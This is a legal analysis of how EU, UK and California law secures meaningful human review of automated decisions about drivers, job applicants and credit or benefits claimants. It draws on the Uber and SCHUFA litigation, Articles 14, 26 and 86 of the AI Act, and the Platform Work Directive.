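All of these cases began with people who wanted to know the reasons for decisions that had harmed them. In France, 171 drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the CNIL in 2020. The Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped drivers request data about the decisions that affected them. The App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange brought the Amsterdam cases. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* presents that litigation as a prime example of workers using data protection rights as leverage. The general right to see one's personal data suits this purpose because it applies whether or not a human took part in the decision, so people can use it before they know whether they have a case under Article 22.

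Much of the evidence came from routine documents. Uber's privacy notice mentioned automated decision-making and gave deactivating fraudulent users as an example. The three drivers who won had received messages that gave no details, while Uber had told the driver who lost what behaviour it objected to. With only four drivers, this difference could be chance, but someone who has studied a file can usually describe what is in it. In the German cases, the date SCHUFA sent the score and the date of the bank's refusal are enough to raise the presumption. SCHUFA's letter gives the first date and the bank's letter gives the second.

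Nobody seems to have shown the Amsterdam judges an override rate or a log of time spent per file. Uber lost because its evidence was thin, and the same lack of evidence had hurt the drivers two years earlier. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported the union's complaint that the 2021 judgments made drivers prove they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency. The appeal judges instead expected Uber, as the reviewers' employer, to explain what the reviewers had contributed. When neither side has good evidence about the quality of a review, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof.

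A company could try to meet the appeal court's standard by producing files in which its staff disagreed with the software. These would be much better evidence than a written protocol, but the company would choose them, and a handful of overrides reveals little about the thousands of cases in which staff agreed.

### The "second-class right" argument

In 2022 the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre, argued that Article 22 is an unenforceable "second-class right". Much of what has happened since supports this. The first French complaint about Uber took six years to lead to a fine under Article 22, which may be overturned in the appeal. In Amsterdam, the drivers needed a union, an appeal and then a further court order to make Uber comply. The German claimants received their letters from SCHUFA in 2023 and are still waiting for a final decision on what SCHUFA must explain. Many people would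 not complain at all. The Dutch authority found in 2026 that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, PPC Land reports.

It is now too strong to call Article 22 of the GDPR unenforceable. Since 2022, the Court of Justice has applied it to credit bureaus, an appeal court has rejected a company's account of its own reviewers, and the Dutch data protection authority has imposed the second-largest GDPR fine so far. In a smaller case, a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting them.

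Drivers are also trying to extend Article 22 to everyday decisions about their work. A Dutch foundation has brought a collective action for people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020. The extract from its summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement. Economists working for the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data now earn less per hour, with an average loss of 7,508 euros a year. Uber has yet to answer these claims in court. The foundation obtained the underlying data through access requests, so the drivers have more evidence at the start than drivers in earlier cases had.

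A narrower version of the "second-class" objection still holds. Judges and authorities have acted where a company had no reviewer or could not explain what its reviewers contributed. None of these cases required a ruling on a trained reviewer who has authority but has only six minutes for a file that needs ten, or who gets a poor appraisal for disagreeing too often. The Amsterdam court's narrow reading of the right to an explanation also favours companies in situations like these, because the right no longer applies once a company can document that a human made the decision.

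The EDPB's 2027 joint enforcement action on automated recruitment could reach some of these cases, because it does not depend on complaints. This matters more in recruitment than in ride-hailing, because rejected applicants typically get a single email and never meet the other candidates. Uber's drivers knew they had lost their accounts and could find one another through a union, and the EU has since adopted a Platform Work Directive for workers like them.

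The SCHUFA ruling may also be relevant to recruitment. If an employer draws strongly on a ranking bought from a software company, the software company may itself be making automated decisions about applicants. If the employer says that its own recruiters decide, the Amsterdam judgment suggests that the authority could first ask how many low-ranked applicants the recruiters invited anyway, and ask to see the files.

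## Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, a recruiter's part in a rejection is usually examined after the applicant has been turned down. The EU's AI Act deals with the same problem earlier, by regulating how a company builds decision software and how its customers staff the review. These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, a few days before the first were due to start, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most decisions about people and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

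### Which systems are high-risk

Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6, these are AI in products such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, and AI intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III. Decisions about people mostly come under Annex III, whose areas include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* places software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness under Annex III. The annex also covers software that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for benefits.

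It is harder to tell whether Annex III covers the stroke patient's insurer. For private health insurance, the annex lists risk assessment and pricing but not claims checking, although it does cover public authorities' decisions about access to health care.

A provider can argue that its system is not high-risk even though the use is on the list. The exception, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

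- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment.

Freshfields, a law firm, gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a task that may fall outside the high-risk category. Software that copies dates and qualifications from CVs into a table might therefore be exempt. Software that scores the CVs would not be, because a system on the Act's high-risk list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their likely performance at work. An employer can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a recruiter make the decision, but the provider of a scoring tool remains subject to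 the AI Act however much the recruiter contributes.

The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies. It must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and give authorities the reasons on request. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, which will not bind the courts. Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification* quotes a passage that describes the provision as an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Enzai expects the provision to help fewer providers than headlines suggest.

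### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the oversight rule in five paragraphs. The first requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The word "effectively" matters because a screen that displays a recommendation and an "approve" button would let someone watch the system but do little to change what it does.

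Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot sell a badly inaccurate tool for ranking job applicants and rely on recruiters to catch its mistakes.

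Under paragraph 3, oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, such as an override command, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having two recruiters look at every rejection. It can also do both. In either case, the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on sale, when it may know little about the offices where people will use it.

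Paragraph 4 contains the most specific requirements. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
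- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt safely.

The fourth ability, the Act's power to override, covers both a recruiter who ignores a low score before deciding and one who reverses a rejection the software has already recorded. The words "in any particular situation" suggest that a provider could not limit overrides to, say, 5% of cases or to scores near the cut-off. But the paragraph governs how the provider supplies the system, and does not directly forbid anyone to punish the recruiter for using this ability.

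Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers must be able to intervene, have the necessary information, be free to act, and want to act. The list in Article 14(4) covers the first two fairly well but has little on the other two, apart from the item on automation bias.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Either of them can therefore block the action by declining to confirm.

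How much the second person adds depends on how "separately" the two people check a match. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both would confirm only one false match in 25. If the second sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate remains one in five. If both trust the same system for the same reasons, the rate would fall somewhere in between. Uber also required two employees to agree before closing a driver's account, and the Amsterdam appeal judges still found its human review largely symbolic.

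The two-person check is not required for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

### The deployer's duty in Article 26

Article 14 concerns the product, while Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes the same division, in which providers are responsible for the basic oversight tools and deployers then assign suitable people.

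An organisation can fail each of the four requirements separately. A benefits office might assign oversight to a new clerk who has no training in the software, or to an experienced one who is only allowed to forward objections to a supervisor. If the clerk is trained and may change the result but has no access to the claimant's file, the office has arguably failed to provide support. The Act does not define or quantify any of the four terms. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, argues that the Act clearly calls for human oversight but is much less clear about what users of AI systems have to do.

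An organisational chart shows only who reports to whom, so it is not enough to prove compliance. The IAPP's article describes teams that assume it is. The chart may even count against the deployer if it places the reviewer under a manager whose bonus depends on the number of files closed.

Other duties in Article 26 could produce better evidence. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, and tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Some deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system, and DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. An inspector can compare that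 description with what the reviewers actually do.

### The gap between provider and deployer

Suppose an employer buys ranking software with a button that puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist. The button works, the manual explains it, and an on-screen notice warns recruiters not to rely too heavily on the score. But every month the head of recruitment circulates the names of those who used the button most and asks them to justify themselves, and after a while hardly anyone uses it.

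The provider has probably complied with Article 14(4) by giving recruiters the ability to override the system, but the employer discouraged them from doing so. As DLA Piper points out, deployers control who reviews decisions, how much time reviewers have, how managers measure productivity and what happens when a reviewer disagrees.

Whether the employer has broken Article 26(2) depends on what "authority" means. The employer could argue that authority requires only permission to override, which its rules give every recruiter, and that asking staff to explain their decisions is normal management. It could also cite Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

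A rejected applicant would argue that the Act lists authority alongside "necessary support", and that a recruiter who can expect trouble for every override has neither in practice. This reading seems better, because Article 26(3) leaves employers free to choose how to implement oversight, and an employer that deters its reviewers from intervening is not implementing it. But the text does not mention pressure or reprisals, so a court would have to infer protection against them from the Act's general wording.

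The provider could narrow the gap through its instructions for use. Article 14(3) lets it identify measures for the deployer to implement, and Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow the instructions. If they required ten minutes per file and prohibited managers from ranking recruiters by their overrides, the monthly list would breach the instructions, which is much easier to prove than a lack of authority. A lawyer might argue that the provider must include such rules, because managers discouraging overrides is a reasonably foreseeable form of misuse. But the provider has a good commercial reason to omit them, since they would make a competitor's product look cheaper to run.

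Some obstacles to overriding a system come from its provider. DLA Piper observes that disagreeing with a system may require more justification than agreeing with it. If approval takes one click and an override requires three screens and a written reason, the interface discourages overrides, and an inspector can see that without visiting any employer. Responsibility is less clear if the provider sold a neutral interface and the employer configured it to require the reasons.

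Buyers can deal with part of this by contract. DLA Piper suggests agreeing in advance whether the system records overrides and the reasons for them, who may pause the system, and how quickly. National law can go further for employees, because the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows member states to keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers. It also allows collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, so an employer and a union could agree not to count overrides in anyone's appraisal.

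### Testing awareness of automation bias

The duty to enable awareness of automation bias is the hardest part of Article 14 to test, because knowing about the bias does not ensure that a reviewer resists it. A provider might comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. A recruiter could read it, explain automation bias to an inspector, and still approve all of the software's rejections without opening a file. Another recruiter who has never heard of automation bias might check every file out of habit.

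A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the system doesn't show that the reviewers are biased toward accepting its output, because they would also agree often with a good system. Even where recruiters are biased in this way, the cause may be a daily quota that the provider didn't know about.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and working context as causes of automation bias, and they question whether lawmakers should have regulated the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, objects more broadly that both the GDPR and the AI Act neglect the quality of human oversight. She argues that deployers should have to assess continuously and rigorously whether oversight works, because without such checks it may fail to protect people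 and could even make matters worse for them. Her criteria for reviewers include competence, knowledge and moral character, and an inspector would find moral character even harder to measure than awareness of bias.

Defenders of the Act can reply that a statute is the wrong place for a test protocol. The EU usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a reference to a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves propose that the standards refer to the state of research on automation bias.

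A standard could, for example, require the provider to give trained users 200 cases in which the software is wrong 20 times. If they accept 12 of the wrong outputs without the on-screen warning and 11 with it, the warning has almost no effect. The test would also have to count how many of the 180 correct outputs users reject, because otherwise a provider could pass by making them suspicious of everything. This test would measure awareness, but it would not reproduce the employer's quota or the head of recruitment's monthly list, so deployers would need their own guidance.

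The reply is convincing in principle, but the standards and guidance are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the delay in preparing standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and also mentions delays to the alternative guidance. It extends the Commission's task of writing guidelines, which already covered Article 14, to Article 26. This is an improvement, because guidelines on Article 26 could explain what authority and support mean. But the Regulation sets no deadline for them, although it sets one of 1 August 2027 for guidance on how the Act fits with product safety law.

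According to datalawgy, in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk and do not address compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. The consultation on the draft ended on 23 July 2026, almost six months after the original deadline for the final version.

The EU has relaxed a related duty in Article 4 of the Act, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and the new text adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A deployer of a high-risk system should not be able to use this wording to defend having an untrained reviewer, because Article 26(2) still separately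 requires the "necessary" competence and training.

### Authorities, fines and complaints

National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of these duties. Such authorities originate in product safety law, under which they remove dangerous toys and machines from sale. For AI, the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* lists powers to obtain providers' documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. These powers are well suited to finding a missing override function. To find out whether a manager discourages overrides, an authority would need to examine appraisals and internal emails and interview the reviewers.

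The 2026 amendment makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, if the same company or group developed both the model and the system. Several exceptions apply. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations.

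This arrangement extends the gap between provider and deployer to enforcement. If a model developer sells its own hiring tool to an unrelated employer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer. The Office can question the engineers who built the override button, but the national authority is responsible for dealing with the recruiters who stopped using it. The two bodies must cooperate, and a good investigation would need both.

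Several countries were not ready for this work. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025. When the Future of Privacy Forum checked in the summer of 2026, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a designated contact point without reservations, and three more had done so pending a final national decision.

Fines for breaching the oversight duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu applies this ceiling to providers, whose obligations include Article 14, and to deployers under Article 26. A company with a turnover of 2 billion euros could face a fine of up to 60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and for somewhat larger ones with fewer than 750 employees, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts. Such a company with a turnover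 of 100 million euros could be fined at most 3 million. The GDPR's ceiling for breaches of its Article 22 is higher, at 4%, so an authority that can choose between the two laws may prefer the GDPR.

Authorities must consider how responsible the company was, given its technical and organisational measures, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. A written instruction not to override would be damaging evidence of both responsibility and intent or negligence. Public bodies may avoid fines entirely, because each member state decides how far they can be fined. This matters for benefits decisions, where the deployer is usually a public office.

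Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, this right belongs to "any natural or legal person", so a complainant need not have been harmed by a decision. A union could complain, or a recruiter whose manager had forbidden overrides. Recruiters are valuable witnesses because they know about pressure that isn't recorded in logs.

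Authorities must take complaints into account in their surveillance work, but Article 85 does not entitle complainants to a decision, let alone a new review of the rejected application. Complainants also have to find the right office. The AI Office has an online form for systems under its supervision, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complaints about other systems go to national authorities through their own procedures.

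### The right to an explanation

Article 86 may be the Act's most useful provision for a rejected applicant. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that based a decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken".

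Unlike the GDPR right that the Amsterdam court applied in the Uber cases, the AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions that a person made with the software's help. An employer that defeats a GDPR claim by proving that a recruiter made the decision may therefore still owe the applicant an explanation under the AI Act.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. An applicant who does not know how much the recruiter contributed to the decision would be wise to rely on both Article 86 and the GDPR.

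It is unclear how much an explanation would reveal about the reviewer. An honest account of the system's "role" should tell the applicant whether the recruiter saw the application before or after the score, and whether a low score normally leads to rejection. The article does not expressly require the employer to disclose its override rate or how long the recruiter spent on the file. The article is also not on the list of duties subject to the 15 million euro ceiling on fines. Member states must set their own penalties for breaching it, although the AI Office can fine companies it supervises for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to them.

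### The 2026 delay

Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. For the uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit and benefits, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are still missing.

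The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The rights to complain and to receive an explanation are in a different chapter, so on a literal reading of the amended dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, both have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation, in Article 86, depends on there being a "high-risk AI system", and the article that defines such systems does not apply to Annex III until December 2027. A deployer who receives a request before then will probably argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. The applicant could answer that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

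If a system was on the market before the relevant starting date, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. "Operators" includes deployers as well as providers, so an employer that uses an unchanged older system has no duty under Article 26(2) to assign competent reviewers with authority. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to that employer.

According to the European Parliament and Council, the exemption lets a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline keep selling others of the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A ranking tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold to new employers in 2031 without having to meet Article 14.

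Software rarely stays the same for that long, so the effect of the exemption will depend on what authorities regard as a significant change. Most hiring tools would lose the exemption fairly soon if retraining the model on new data counts, but some could keep it for many years if only a complete redesign does. The rule could discourage better oversight, since a provider that rebuilds its review screen to make overrides easier might lose the exemption and have to comply with the whole Act.

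Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same date. A benefits office with an old system will therefore have to give its clerks the necessary training, authority and support by then, while a bank or private employer with a system of the same age may never have to.

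## Laws that define or protect the power to override

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to give reviewers authority, but it doesn't expressly protect a recruiter whose manager punishes overrides. A court would have to interpret "authority" to include that protection. The EU's Platform Work Directive expressly gives this protection to people who oversee the algorithms of companies like Uber. The United Kingdom and California focus instead on what the reviewer does, and both use the quality of human involvement to decide whether a decision counts as automated.

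### Oversight under the Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Software assigns their tasks, sets their pay and can cut off their accounts. The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), contains rules on when a courier or driver counts as an employee, but its chapter on algorithmic management also protects the self-employed.

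That chapter covers systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it therefore applies even when a manager makes the decision with the software's help.

Article 10 requires platforms to oversee these systems. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how individual decisions affect the people who work through the platform. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

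Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any equally harmful decision. There is no exception for consent or contracts. The automated deactivations for which the Dutch authority fined Uber would have broken this rule even if Uber had shown that its contracts with drivers made automation necessary.

Article 10(5) does not specify what the human being must contribute. If a clerk approves 500 suspensions an hour and has no influence on the result, the better reading is that the software made those decisions, although a platform could argue that the clerk made them. If the clerk's approval were enough, a platform could comply by paying someone to click, and the rule would achieve almost nothing.

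### The protection of overseers

Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to employ enough people for effective oversight. These people must have the competence, training and authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions". The article also protects them from dismissal "or its equivalent", disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

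The words "or its equivalent" should protect a freelance overseer whose contract the platform ends. "Other adverse treatment" is broad enough to cover a lost bonus or a move to night shifts. The protection does not depend on the overseer being right, so someone who reinstates a courier in good faith is still protected if the courier later turns out to have committed fraud. A platform could presumably still discipline an overseer who reinstated accounts for bribes or without reading any of the files, because neither is really exercising the function. Most disputes will probably fall between these cases, and the parties will disagree about whether the platform acted because of poor work or because of the overrides.

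It is less clear who counts as an overseer. An analyst on a platform's fraud team, for example, might decide whether to suspend accounts that software has flagged. The platform could argue that Article 10(2) protects only staff with the function of "oversight and evaluation", such as those who prepare the evaluation due every two years, and that the analyst is just the human being whom Article 10(5) requires to make such decisions. It could add that Article 11 requires the contact person who explains decisions to workers to have competence, training and authority but does not mention protection, which would suggest that the legislators chose deliberately whom to protect.

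The analyst could reply that Article 10(2) mentions overriding automated decisions, and that people who only write evaluations every two years have no decisions to override. This seems the stronger argument, because otherwise the protection would not cover the staff under the most pressure to agree with the software. But no court has ruled on it, and a national law could settle the question by explicitly covering everyone who decides on a suspension.

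An overseer may also find the protection hard to enforce. If a driver loses an account after asserting rights under the directive and presents facts that suggest retaliation, Article 23 requires the platform to prove that it had another reason. But this rule and the right to redress in Article 18 cover only people who perform platform work, and an overseer is usually an ordinary office employee. Overseers must therefore rely on whatever remedies national law gives them, and they may have to prove the employer's motive themselves.

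A reviewer's legal protection also depends on where they work. Uber's fraud reviewers in the Amsterdam case worked in Kraków. Polish law would normally govern the dismissal of an employee there, even one who reviewed drivers in Milan, so Italy's platform rules may do little to protect that employee.

### Review after the decision

Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. For the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Uber's messages to three of the Amsterdam drivers, which gave no details, would not have met this requirement.

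The worker, or a representative, can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. The article is headed "Human review", but its text sets no qualifications for the reviewer and does not require someone who had no part in the original decision. Compliance depends on the quality of the reply, which a court can read.

The platform must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision", which most naturally means the original decision. On that reading, the correction can be due before the platform has to reply to the request for review. If a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and the driver requests a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March but the reply only by 24 March. Article 11 also excludes workers who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms,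 so some self-employed people are covered by the overseers required under Article 10 but have no right to this review.

Article 21 addresses the lack of evidence that hurt both sides in the Amsterdam litigation. Courts and authorities must be able to order a platform to disclose any relevant evidence under its control, and courts can extend this to confidential information. A suspended driver could ask a judge to make the platform disclose the time logs and override rate of the team that made the decision. Unions and other bodies with a legitimate interest can bring proceedings for workers or support them.

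Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 "as far as data-protection matters are concerned", and fines can reach the GDPR's higher ceiling. The quality of the decision about a driver's account is clearly a data-protection matter, but an authority might regard an overseer's lost bonus as a labour dispute and leave it to an employment court.

### The missed deadline

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass those laws. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and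 Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Germany, which has the EU's largest labour market, had not published a draft by late September (Eurofound, 2026).

Under settled EU case law, a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a delivery platform dismisses an overseer in Berlin for overriding its software, the overseer therefore cannot rely on Article 10(2) alone. German judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot add a protection that the law's wording excludes.

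On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported. Its next step would be to send letters of formal notice. Countries that missed the deadlines for several other directives in 2026 had two months to reply to such letters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

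### The UK's statutory test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* later replaced Article 22 of that law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". European authorities had already read the old Article 22 this way, but British courts now have to apply the phrase as law.

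The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement, and could use this power to rule out batch approval or to declare a ten-second glance sufficient.

The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An opportunity that an officer never used would meet this standard, but it should not be enough under the general test.

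### What the UK regulator expects of a reviewer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The Information Commission took over its functions on 30 September, as the government announced in DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things a human reviewer should do or have:

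- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not sufficient, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of the involvement.

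The fifth criterion is weaker than its Dutch equivalent. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The Dutch authority's example of the dentist's appointment showed why clocking-in data alone may not be enough. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO does expect a reviewer to consider new evidence from the person affected, but only in a later review of a solely automated decision.

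The ICO has also examined how employers use recruitment software. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their tools only supported managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were making the decisions. In its case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager has been told in training to review every score. The manager looks closely at the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the decisions about the red candidates were solely automated.

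This approach is useful because each rejection is judged separately, so an employer cannot point to an hour-long interview with the successful candidate as proof that a human considered everyone else. An authority can also investigate the quality of review more easily, by comparing how long managers spent on red and green files. An employer would struggle to explain four minutes for green files and three seconds for red ones, although equal times would not prove that the review was meaningful.

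None of the five criteria covers what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the software. The regulator had been clearer in 2019, when it wrote in a blog post that reviewers should be confident they would not be penalised for an override, according to a summary by Data Protection Report. A lawyer could still argue that a reviewer who fears a penalty lacks "discretion", the third criterion.

The guidance is not yet final. Burges Salmon notes that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

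### More freedom to automate

The same Act allows more automated decisions than before. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British employer can now let software reject applicants without getting their explicit consent or showing that a contract makes this necessary. The employer still needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal bases, but the Act doesn't let solely automated decisions rely on the new basis of "recognised" legitimate interests.

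Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data. A British insurer could automatically refuse the stroke patient care on the basis of health data only if the patient explicitly consented, or if a substantial public interest and either a contract or a law supported the decision.

For all other significant decisions, people keep four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to put their case, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the result. While Parliament was considering the bill, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it would remove the existing right to meaningful human involvement for every decision that did not use sensitive data. The organisation has a month to respond to a request, or up to three months in complex cases, and an employer may have filled the job by then.

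Like Germany's section 37a, the reform reduces but does not remove the incentive to fake human review. An employer that falsely claims human involvement breaks the law by failing to provide the safeguards, but candidates who never hear about the software are unlikely to complain.

### California's three-part definition

California has the shortest definition of the three. The state's privacy agency approved regulations on automated decision-making technology on 24 July 2025, as the National Law Review's *What You Need to Know About California's Finalized CCPA Amendments* (2025) reported. The regulations implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to larger businesses and protects employees and job applicants. Businesses that use this technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027.

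The technology is any that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* explains. Significant decisions include those on loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. A tool replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output without human involvement. For there to be human involvement, according to an analysis in the National Law Review, a person must:

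- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second part requires the reviewer to carry out the review, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires that overseers be able to do so. A loan officer who approves refusals without reading them does not meet the definition, even with full authority and excellent training. The reviewer must also look beyond the output to "any other information that is relevant." This is closer to the Dutch position on the dentist's appointment than to the ICO's example, although a business will try to read "relevant" narrowly.

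Under the regulations, a business that meets all three parts is not using automated decision-making technology, so it does not have to notify people before using the tool, let them opt out, or explain on request how the tool worked in their case. According to another analysis in the National Law Review, relatively senior staff are likely to do the reviewing because they have the necessary authority. But a vice-president with 400 applications to review probably has too little time to analyse them.

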